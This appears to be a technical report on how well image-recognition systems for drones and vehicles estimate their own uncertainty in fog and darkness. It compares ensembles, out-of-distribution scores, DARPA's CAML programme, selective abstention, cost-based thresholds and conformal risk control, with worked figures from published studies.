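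Carlotti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with photographs of house numbers. Given one random image of each kind, the new method assigned the house number higher uncertainty 97% of the time, compared with 96% for a deep ensemble and 75% for the original evidential method. Without d(x), the figure fell to 50%, the same as chance. The method's ability to flag unfamiliar images therefore comes entirely from measuring how close they are to the training data, which makes it closely related to the distance-aware networks.

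### How the families compare on changed images

Newer tests support Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles hold up best on corrupted images, though the ensembles are still far from calibrated. Zamyatin and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested four methods at the highest corruption severity. One was BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing weights among all members and multiplying them by a different small set of numbers for each member.

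| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

On corrupted images, the ensemble's calibration error was about a third lower than the single network's, but still almost 30 times as large as its own error on clean images. These figures combine many types of corruption, so they do not show how the methods rank in fog alone.

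BatchEnsemble did little better than a single network because its members were almost identical. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble matched or beat deep ensembles on some shifted datasets, but those datasets contained tabular data rather than images. Zamyatin and colleagues also say that larger networks with longer training might narrow the gap.

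Evidential learning does poorly in the newest comparison. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at separating ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar ones, while the original evidential method and a later variant were among the worst. At picking out likely mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures, a plain single network was hard to beat, and both evidential methods did worse. The benchmark did not include Carlotti and colleagues' repaired version, whose good results come from much smaller tests.

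An uncertainty method's rank depends heavily on the task. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on photographs that many people had labelled, which let them estimate how ambiguous each picture was and measure how much of a model's expected error was avoidable. Some of the best methods for finding avoidable error were among the worst on another task, and vice versa. A high rank at spotting unfamiliar objects is therefore weak evidence that an ATR system's uncertainty rises when fog causes mistakes, and a developer who wants to know whether it does has to test it directly.

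### What fits on a drone or vehicle?

Suppose a drone's computer takes 30 milliseconds to run its recognition network once. If it runs several passes one after another, the approximate times are as follows.

| Method | Kind of uncertainty it is meant to capture | Passes per image | Time per image | Networks in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Data and model | 5 | 150 ms | 5 |
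| Monte Carlo dropout | Data and model | 20 | 600 ms | 1 |
| Variational Bayesian network | Data and model | 20 | 600 ms | 2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | Model | 1 | Just over 30 ms | 1 |
| SNGP | Data and model | 1 | Just over 30 ms | 1 |
| DDU | Model, with softmax entropy for data | 1 | Just over 30 ms | 1 |
| Evidential network | Data and model | 1 | About 30 ms | 1 |

The pass counts follow Gillis and Trappenberg and the settings in *Evidential Transformation Network*, but the times are simple multiples of the time for one pass. On real hardware, memory limits and heat can affect the delay as much as arithmetic does, so developers have to measure it on the device itself.

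Running a full ensemble on every video frame would cut the drone's rate from 33 images a second to fewer than seven, and dropout would cut it to fewer than two. But a vehicle usually stays in view for some time, so the drone could run one network on every frame and the other four once a second. The extra runs would take 120 milliseconds of each second, leaving time for about 29 images. Repeating only the last layer with dropout would also reduce computation, though Gillis and Trappenberg report that this recovers only part of the benefit.

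Developers can also do the extra computation during training instead of on the drone. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network needs only a single pass at run time, and its model uncertainty does fall as the training set grows. In their tests, it was among the best evidential methods at both flagging unfamiliar images and detecting mistakes. However, a network that copies an ensemble will also copy the ensemble's confidence when all its members make the same mistake. For a drone that has to work in fog, spare computing power may be better used to run a second network on radar data, because fog is much less likely to cause the same errors in both sensors.

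## Can a system detect that an image is too degraded to trust?

A drone's computer could check each image before anyone relies on its label, and refer doubtful cases to a person or another sensor. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts this by scoring how much an input differs from the training data. Many OOD methods can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Four OOD scores

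The simplest OOD score is the ordinary confidence score, called the maximum softmax probability. A low value marks the image as suspicious. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that the probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

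E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar images should have low energy. Suppose one image gives logits of 5, 2 and 0 for tank, truck and armoured carrier, and another gives 2, −1 and −3. Softmax gives "tank, 0.95" for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are −5.05 and −2.05, so the second image looks less familiar. Energy can help when an unfamiliar image produces lower logits overall.

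The Mahalanobis distance uses the features h that feed the network's last layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a formula equivalent to

M(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and V describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. A difference counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an image differs from the tank average by 0.5 in both. The first difference adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25.

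The nearest-neighbour score compares an image with individual training images instead of class averages:

N(x) = ‖u − u₍ₘ₎‖

Here u is the image's feature vector scaled to length 1, and u₍ₘ₎ is the mth closest such vector among the training images. The score requires no assumption about how each class's features are distributed, but the system has to store and search the training features, which can be a burden on a drone.

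### How to measure a score and set a threshold

Researchers usually measure how well an OOD score works by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images correctly flagged against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

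The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) measures errors at a single threshold, and researchers define it in two ways. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) set the threshold to accept 95% of known images and report the share of unknown images it also accepts. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat unknown images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown ones.

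A developer with no examples of the failure can set only the kind of threshold that Yang and colleagues use. With 1,000 held-out clear images, the developer sets the threshold at the 950th-lowest OOD score, and the system flags any image that scores above it. About 5% of later images will then cause false alarms, as long as they resemble the held-out ones. In fog, the system might flag half of the vehicles it would have named correctly. The threshold also doesn't guarantee how many bad images the system will catch.

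OpenOOD measures how well the scores separate known classes from unknown ones. "Near" unknown classes resemble the known ones, and "far" unknown classes are easier to tell apart from them. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88 | 91 | 76 | 85 |
| Energy | 88 | 91 | 76 | 89 |
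| Mahalanobis distance | 84 | 90 | 55 | 74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91 | 93 | 71 | 90 |

No method in the benchmark was best on every dataset. On near classes in ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing, although *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that rescaling the features solves much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of unknown images to tune methods with adjustable settings, so a developer without such images might get worse results.

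### Flag the tank in fog, or recognise it?

These tests measure how well a score flags unknown classes. A tank in fog is a known class seen under changed conditions (covariate shift), and researchers disagree about how an OOD method should treat it.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a system used at night needs a detector for covariate shift, because its performance may drop even on familiar categories. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats sensitivity to covariate shift as desirable. Yang and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that machine learning is supposed to generalise beyond its training images, so a good system should recognise familiar objects even when their appearance changes and flag only unknown classes. They call this full-spectrum OOD detection.

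In their clearest test, Yang and colleagues used a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with letters and pictures of clothing as the unknown images. When the known images were all MNIST digits, maximum softmax probability separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 96%. The AUROC fell to 36% when they also counted digits from two other sources, including photographs of house numbers, as known. At 36%, a letter or a picture of clothing usually received a higher confidence score than a digit.

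Yang and colleagues' own method, SEM, tries to remove the effect of image style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

The first term estimates how common the image's high-level features are in the training data. The second does the same for low-level statistics from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. If a change of style lowers both terms equally, SEM stays the same. The method raised AUROC on the digit test from 36% to 88%.

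The improvement was much smaller in the test closest to bad weather, where the known images included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. On near classes, SEM had an AUROC of 76%, against 72% for softmax. Subtracting the style term also assumes that style and content are independent, which is false in thick fog because the fog hides the content too.

OpenOOD repeated the full-spectrum test on ImageNet, adding corrupted photographs, new photographs of the same classes, and images of those classes in other visual styles to the known images. Softmax's AUROC on near classes fell from 76% to 61%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. The best combination, a feature-based score with AugMix training, reached 70%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its method did about as well as similar ones on this kind of test, while ASH, a 2023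 method that prunes and rescales a network's internal signals, did best.

One explanation is that many OOD scores respond more to appearance than to class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared known objects in unfamiliar visual styles with unknown objects in ordinary photographs. Modern methods were better at flagging the known objects, even when both groups were about equally similar visually to the training images. A modest change in appearance also made OOD scores noticeably worse when the correct label and the model's answer stayed the same.

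Full-spectrum results have two weaknesses as a guide to fog. The benchmark alters only the known images, whereas real fog covers familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike. It also counts every flag on an altered known image as a mistake, even if the classifier has misnamed the object. The ImageNet classifier was right on 76% of the original known images but on only 54% of the original and altered known images combined. Given the sizes of the sets, it was right on about a third of the altered images, so many of the supposed false alarms were useful warnings.

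Li and colleagues doubt that a classifier can reliably detect even objects from classes it wasn't trained on. It learns only the features that separate its training classes, and these may not distinguish a new object from a familiar one. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 54%.

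In larger tests on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features to separate known from unknown images. On the harder datasets, it could not separate them cleanly even though it was trained on examples of both, so the features evidently lacked some of the necessary information, at least in a form that a simple classifier could use. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions depended on which unknown images the developer wanted to detect. Bad weather and poor light could pose the same problem, because directions that reveal fog may not reveal snow or darkness.

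### Is this answer likely to be wrong?

The earlier calculation for a visibility of 500 m suggests that a system should judge reliability by the distance of each object rather than flag or accept every foggy image. With camera noise, the model is right about 93% of the time for a vehicle at 50 m, so flagging all fog would discard a reliable answer. At 500 m it is right only 54% of the time, so a system that accepts all fog would also accept what is almost a guess.

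Failure prediction means estimating whether a particular answer is wrong, whatever the cause. By this criterion, the system should recognise the near tank and flag both the far one and every unknown vehicle. The distinction also matters in robot control. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that robots can complete a task even when their internal features are far from those of the reference runs.

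Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared OOD scores, softmax confidence and other methods on this task. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among the answers a system keeps over all possible thresholds. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Keeping the top one, two, three, four or five gives error rates of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, so the AURC is about 0.20. If both wrong answers came last, it would be 0.13.

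The table gives their results for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The values are AURCs multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14 | 21 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69 | 83 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with one set of unknown classes but did worse than softmax confidence on corrupted images. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence over a realistic range of failures. The result for corrupted images averages fog and snow with blur, noise and other damage, so it does not show which score works best in fog.

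More recent work largely agrees. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on small photographs and found that simple scores based on class probabilities were best at spotting mistakes on known classes. Other kinds of score worked better on unknown classes, and the best choice depended on the network and on how different the unknown classes were. They did not test bad weather.

Another approach is to alter an image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, including rotation, blur and added noise. On clean images, the resulting consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes. For one group of convolutional networks the AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the test took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

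Kalita and Singh's explanation is based on the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. A small change to the image can switch the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close that gap. The original output already contains the margin, so the extra passes add information only if the logits of wrong answers move more than those of right answers with the same margin. On clean images, they hardly moved more. The extra test beat the margin on images with added noise, but not on types of damage that weren't used to develop it. A check that works on grainy night images may therefore fail in fog.

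Rounding can make a plain confidence score less reliable. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of images, so those images could no longer be ranked by confidence. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with 32-bit numbers and 69% with 16-bit numbers. Developers often use low-precision arithmetic to save power on small devices, so this could easily happen on a drone. Applying temperature scaling before softmax reduces the problem.

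Plain confidence is therefore the best available score for predicting mistakes on known classes, and an OOD score may help with unknown ones. But confidence can still be unreliable in severe weather. When fog is so thick that confidence hardly ranks right answers above wrong ones, as happened with Qwen3-VL-2B, no threshold can remove the mistakes without also removing most of the right answers.

### A detector also has to recognise clutter

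Object detectors have an additional problem because a box with high uncertainty may contain either an unknown object or nothing of interest. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, studied this for drones that need to avoid other aircraft. A drone that relies on a single uncertainty threshold may swerve to avoid background clutter or ignore a real obstacle.

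One approach adds a small network to the detector that combines several signals, such as softmax confidence, entropy and how typical the features are of each class. It sorts each box into known object, unknown object or background. On images with simulated weather and sensor damage, it raised the detector's average precision from 49.6% to 58.7%, while speed fell only from 28 to 27 frames per second. A version without a separate background category scored 49.3%, so the gain probably came from removing false boxes.

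The extra network needs examples of unknown objects, and it did much worse when those examples came from unrelated datasets. Loukovitis and colleagues also count a box around a known aircraft as "known" even when the detector mislabels it. Their method can therefore reduce clutter on an operator's screen without warning the operator that a tank has been labeled "truck".

### Monitors that do not use the class output

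A separate monitor can measure the image or the surroundings without using the classifier's output, so it doesn't rely on a confidence score that the weather may have distorted. But the monitor measures only the conditions, so developers still have to find out how often the recognition model fails in them.

**Image quality.** A program can measure contrast, sharpness and noise directly from the pixels. The style term in SEM is a learned version of this, based on the average and spread of the signals in the network's first layer. Before Yang and colleagues added the house numbers to the digit test, this term alone separated near unknown images from known ones with an AUROC of 99.8%. They took this as evidence that the benchmark was too easy, since a score with almost no information about content could solve it. The result also suggests that some changes in image style are easy to detect.

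An image can differ in style from the training images without causing mistakes. A bright snowfield may look very different from them while every vehicle on it remains obvious. An average over the whole image can also miss a local problem, such as a distant tank faded into fog behind a sharp foreground, or thermal crossover in an infrared image.

**Visibility.** The fog equation from earlier can turn contrast into an estimate of visibility. Two similar objects at known distances d₁ and d₂, with contrasts C₁ and C₂, are enough to find β:

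β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

Suppose two similar dark posts stand in front of the same kind of background. The one 100 m away differs from the background by 28 brightness levels, and the one 300 m away differs by 8. The extinction coefficient β is then ln(28/8)/200, or about 0.0063 per metre, and the visibility is about 480 m. If the system also has the distance to a vehicle, it can estimate how much of the vehicle's contrast remains and look up how accurate the model was at that contrast in earlier tests.

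The estimate needs suitable objects at known distances and, like the fog equation, does not work at night or in rain or snow. It would also miss mud on the vehicle, camouflage and damage to the lens.

**Weather type.** A weather classifier labels the condition, such as fog, rain or night, so the system can apply the error rate measured in that condition. As with a separate correction for each kind of weather, the label is coarse, and camera-only estimates have had difficulty isolating fog. The classifier is also usually another neural network, which can assign a wrong label with high confidence in conditions missing from its training data.

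**Sensor metadata.** The camera's exposure time and gain indicate how dim the scene was. The time of day, the sun's position, readings from a nearby weather station and the measured range to the target add information that does not depend on the pixels. These sources take little computation to use, but they describe general conditions rather than the view of a particular target. A weather station two kilometres away can miss a bank of fog in a valley, and no camera setting records whether a tank's engine has been running.

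A second sensor, such as radar or infrared, can provide another answer to compare with the camera's. Suppose each sensor's model distinguishes tanks from trucks correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two models then agree on 68% of vehicles, and 94% of the shared answers are right. If fog cuts the camera model's accuracy to 54% while the radar model stays at 80%, they agree on only 52% of vehicles, and only 82% of the shared answers are right.

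A rise in disagreement between the two models, measured across many vehicles, can reveal a problem without labelled images. Disagreement about a single vehicle does not show which sensor is wrong. The models can also agree and both be wrong if neither includes the vehicle's true class, or if a decoy looks like a tank in both kinds of image. Before comparing the models' answers, the system must match their detections to the same object, which is harder when vehicles stand close together.

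### DARPA's attempt at machine self-assessment

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme to address this problem, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). DARPA said it was needed because autonomous systems could not give real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed their competence. CAML aimed to develop systems that would continuously assess their own performance and report it to people in a form they could easily understand.

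Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects in those conditions with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy but has made fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car had been right 98 times out of 99, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 94.5% to almost 100%. The second car would therefore be the better choice, provided its earlier trips were similar to this one.

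This kind of report is more useful than a score of 0.95 alone because it gives the conditions and the amount of evidence. But "night in the rain" covers both drizzle on a lit street and a downpour on a dark road. The figure is informative only if the system divides conditions finely enough and has enough past results in each group.

The defence company BAE Systems built a system called MindfuL under the programme. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe a test with a simulated self-driving car. A convolutional network estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre if any obstacle was within 8 m. The team generated 80,000 images in the Gazebo simulator, in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

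MindfuL then analysed the network's behaviour in three steps:

1. A statistical method called a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which finds recurring combinations in data, reduced the images to a compact set of conditions. It also used information about the network's performance and internal activity, so that the conditions would reflect what affected competence.
2. The system grouped similar patterns of activity inside the network and called each group a strategy.
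3. Further models learned to predict the likely strategy and the likely size of the error from the conditions.

The strategies can warn of a problem without relying on the network's answer. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 in the dark and has used strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 on a dark image, it is probably processing the image in an unsuitable way. The system can also compare predicted performance with an operator's requirement, for example that the car detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. If the network is likely to fall short, the system can suggest an alternative.

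Planer and Sierchio report three results from the evaluation:

| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Finding the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Predicting the strategy the network will use | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Predicting performance in given conditions | 80% with a short summary of conditions, 99% with the full set |

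The higher figure for correctness comes from an easier task, because a distribution can allow for several strategies. The two figures for fidelity are more relevant to an operator. DARPA wanted reports that were both accurate and easy to understand, but in this test the short summary, though easier to understand, lost much of the accuracy of the full description.

The results are only weak evidence that MindfuL would detect an untrustworthy image in the field. All the images were simulated, and the network estimated distances instead of naming targets. Planer and Sierchio measured its competence on the training data and report no test in weather absent from that data, and no comparison with a plain confidence score. A stronger test would remove all foggy images from the training set, then check whether the predicted error rises as much as the real error when fog appears. Planer and Sierchio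 also describe a fourth measure, reliability, which is how often the system meets the operator's requirements, but give no result for it.

DARPA also funded *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023). *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists CAML beside SAIL-ON, a related DARPA programme on how AI systems can handle new situations in an open world. CAML has ended, and DARPA's *CAML* page lists no successor. Planer and Sierchio planned to improve reliability and extend the method to the control of drone swarms.

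## When should a system withhold a recommendation, and at what cost?

A system abstains when it withholds its answer and passes the case to a person or another sensor, usually because its confidence score is below a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more mistakes but leaves more vehicles unidentified, so someone has to decide how many unidentified vehicles to accept for each mistake avoided.

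### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on it. A developer can set the highest tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize the risk.

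In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) set a maximum error rate in advance. Their system classified almost 60% of a set of ImageNet test photographs and withheld an answer on the rest. With 99.9% probability, the true class was missing from its five best guesses for no more than 2% of the photographs it classified.

The earlier calculation with tanks and trucks shows how fog changes the curve. Visibility is again 500 m, the random spread comes from the camera, and the system answers the highest-scoring cases first.

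| Share of vehicles named | Wrong, clear air | Wrong, 250 m away in fog | Wrong, 500 m away in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 33% | 46% |
| 50% | Below 0.01% | 23% | 44% |
| 10% | Below 0.01% | 12% | 40% |

In clear air, withholding answers for the half of the vehicles the model is least certain about removes almost every error. At 500 m in fog, it barely lowers the error rate, because the image no longer contains the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the same confidence threshold doesn't keep the error rate low either. At a threshold of 0.95, this model labels 90% of vehicles in clear air and gets 0.3% of those wrong. At 250 m in fog, it still labels half of the vehicles and gets almost a quarter of those wrong.

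In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real curves of accuracy against the share of cases answered with an ideal curve, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that is 80% accurate could answer 80% of cases without a mistake, or 90% with an 11% error rate. Real models fall short because some images are ambiguous, the model is too weak or its scores rank the answers badly. Small test sets, imperfect training and distribution shift add to the gap.

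Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't close this gap, because at a given coverage the system answers the same cases as before. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, but it left the gap largely unchanged on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks narrowed it the most on that dataset. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, the gap widened, and the images the system still classified were no longer mainly the easy ones.

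In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), Cattelan and Silva measured what share of corrupted ImageNet pictures a ResNet-50 can answer while keeping its clean accuracy of 81%. At the second of five corruption levels, its accuracy on all the pictures was 59%, but it could reach 81% by answering only the 52% with the highest softmax scores. Ranking the pictures instead by their largest logit, adjusted for the overall size of each picture's logits, raised that share to 59%. A perfect ranking would allow 73%. At the highest corruption level, where accuracy on all the pictures was 27%, even a perfect ranking would allow only 33%.

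These shares also assume that the developer knows where to put the threshold on damaged images, which requires labelled examples of them.

### How the costs of errors set the threshold

If someone can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, the threshold follows. Suppose a detector draws a box that has a probability p of containing a real target, and a miss costs as much as λ false alarms. Showing the box costs an expected 1 − p false alarms. Hiding it costs an expected λp. The system should therefore show the box when

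1 − p ≤ λp, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

In surveillance, a miss might be four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives λ = 4 and a threshold of 0.20. The system should show a box with p = 0.30, because the expected loss is 0.7 if it shows the box and 1.2 if it hides it. When the label may lead to an attack, a false identification might be twenty times worse than a miss, which gives λ = 1/20 and a threshold of about 0.95.

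The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose a system in the second role gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.96, just above the threshold. The table uses one miss as its unit, so each false identification counts as 20 misses.

| | Clear air, 96% right | Fog, 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications if the system reports all 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Cost of reporting them | 80 | 400 |
| Cost of withholding them | 96 | 80 |

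In clear air, reporting costs slightly less than withholding. In fog, it costs five times as much, but the score is still 0.96, so the system still reports all 100. The same miscalibration would do no harm in surveillance, because 0.80 and 0.96 are both far above the threshold of 0.20. The error of the scores near the users' chosen threshold is therefore more informative than a system's average calibration error.

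Researchers disagree about whether the cost of abstaining can be quantified. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that Chow, who wrote the first study of abstention, derived the best threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions. El-Yaniv and Wiener later argued that the cost of abstaining is often too hard to quantify, and studied risk and coverage without it.

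Weighing one kind of error against another is especially hard for weapons, since few people would agree on how many missed rocket launchers equal one bus struck by mistake. But any choice of threshold implies a ratio. Anyone who sets a threshold of 0.95 on a calibrated score is treating a false identification as about twenty times worse than a miss, and writing that ratio down at least lets others dispute it.

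### Conformal methods and their condition

With conformal methods, the developer states a tolerable error rate instead of costs, and labelled calibration images determine the threshold.

Conformal prediction produces a set of classes and limits how often the set leaves out the true one. For each calibration image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, the 90th smallest of these values becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the system lists every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For an image with probabilities of 0.55 for tank, 0.35 for self-propelled gun and 0.10 for truck, the system returns "tank or self-propelled gun".

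Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to other kinds of error, such as the share of objects that a detector misses. Their method requires that making the system more cautious never increases the error. Lowering a detector's threshold τ can only reduce its misses, so the developer picks the highest τ for which

(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the miss budget, n is the number of calibration images, and R(τ) is the average share of objects the detector misses in them. The added 1 stands for the worst possible next image, in which the detector misses everything. With a budget of 20%, R(τ) may be at most 19.6% for 199 calibration images and 15.8% for 19.

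In a test on COCO, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a model to miss 10% of the classes present in each photograph on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.96%.

This guarantee holds on average if the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning roughly that it could just as well have been one of them. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for every subgroup. If 90% of the images are clear and the rest are foggy, a detector that misses 15% of the objects in the clear images can miss 60% in the foggy ones and still stay within an overall limit of 20%.

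Persistent weather violates the condition that the guarantee depends on. Once fog settles in a valley, the next thousand images will all be foggy, however rare fog was in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit on the error then rises by the sum, over all calibration images, of the difference between each image's distribution and that of the new image. With 100 calibration images and a difference of 0.01 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum is 1. The guarantee then no longer rules out a miss rate of 100%, though the real rate may be much lower.

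Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured how much ordinary conformal sets degrade on corrupted ImageNet photographs. They calibrated the sets on clean images so that 90% would contain the true class, then tried to repair them using 300 unlabelled corrupted images. Although the true classes of these images are unknown, the model's scores for all possible classes show roughly how the scores have shifted. The repair gives more weight to the calibration images that fit this shift.

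| Corruption severity | Ordinary sets that contain the true class | Classes per ordinary set | Repaired sets that contain the true class | Classes per repaired set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 2.7 | 95% | 29 |
| 3 | 59% | 3.3 | 94% | 123 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.3 | 84% | 266 |

The ordinary sets hardly grew as they became less reliable, so an operator could not have detected the decline from their size. The repaired sets were much more reliable, but a list of 266 possible classes is useless. Better weights could not have solved this. Even when Correia and Louizos calibrated the model on labelled images with the same corruption, it needed an average of 339 classes to reach 90% at severity 5.

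The averages cover 15 kinds of corruption. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested fog alone on small CIFAR-10 photographs and found that only the thickest of three fog levels consistently made the sets less reliable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighting idea to other errors, such as misses.

### A miss budget in real fog and at night

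In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested conformal risk control on YOLOv8x, a detector already trained on COCO, without changing the detector. They used real images from DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and from BDD100K, which they sorted by weather and time of day. In each group, they used half of the images to set a threshold that allowed a miss rate of up to 20%, and tested it on the other half.

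| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN weather together | 25% | Not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same kind of weather | 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28 to 36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

With the single DAWN threshold, misses in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds kept misses within budget everywhere, but at night they did so by showing many false boxes, which the budget does not limit. In the worst group, an operator viewing one image a minute would have to dismiss about 7,000 false boxes an hour.

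No threshold could bring the misses down to 10%, because between 11 and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest that Taylor and colleagues kept. The separate thresholds also depend on a weather label, which the team's camera-only estimators could not reliably provide in fog. The guarantee still assumes that new images resemble the calibration images within each group, so it could fail again in denser fog.

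Taylor and colleagues propose instead to let the user choose λ and to apply the cost rule to every box. A second model, made of many small decision trees, estimates p from 68 measurements of the box, including its score, its size and how crowded the scene is. They fitted this model to 21,831 BDD100K images, and it needs no weather label. Adding up 1 − p over the boxes on the screen also estimates how many are false.

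On new BDD100K images, the estimates had an ECE of about 0.001. This may again reflect the many low-scoring false boxes more than the few that matter, because the detector produced about 150 boxes per training image. On DAWN's fog images, the estimates were too low. The threshold for λ = 10 is about 0.09, but 17% of the boxes with an estimated p near that value were real. Hiding a box just below the threshold was therefore as bad, on average, as about 1.7 false alarms, while showing it would have been as bad as 0.83.

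Taylor and colleagues also found that separate thresholds for each kind of weather did not lower the total cost, which was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This fits the cost rule, in which the right threshold on a calibrated probability is 1 / (1 + λ) in any weather. A miss budget, by contrast, forces the threshold down at night regardless of how many false alarms follow. The team also tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, its confidence scores or the detector's features, but every attempt failed tests they had specified in advance.

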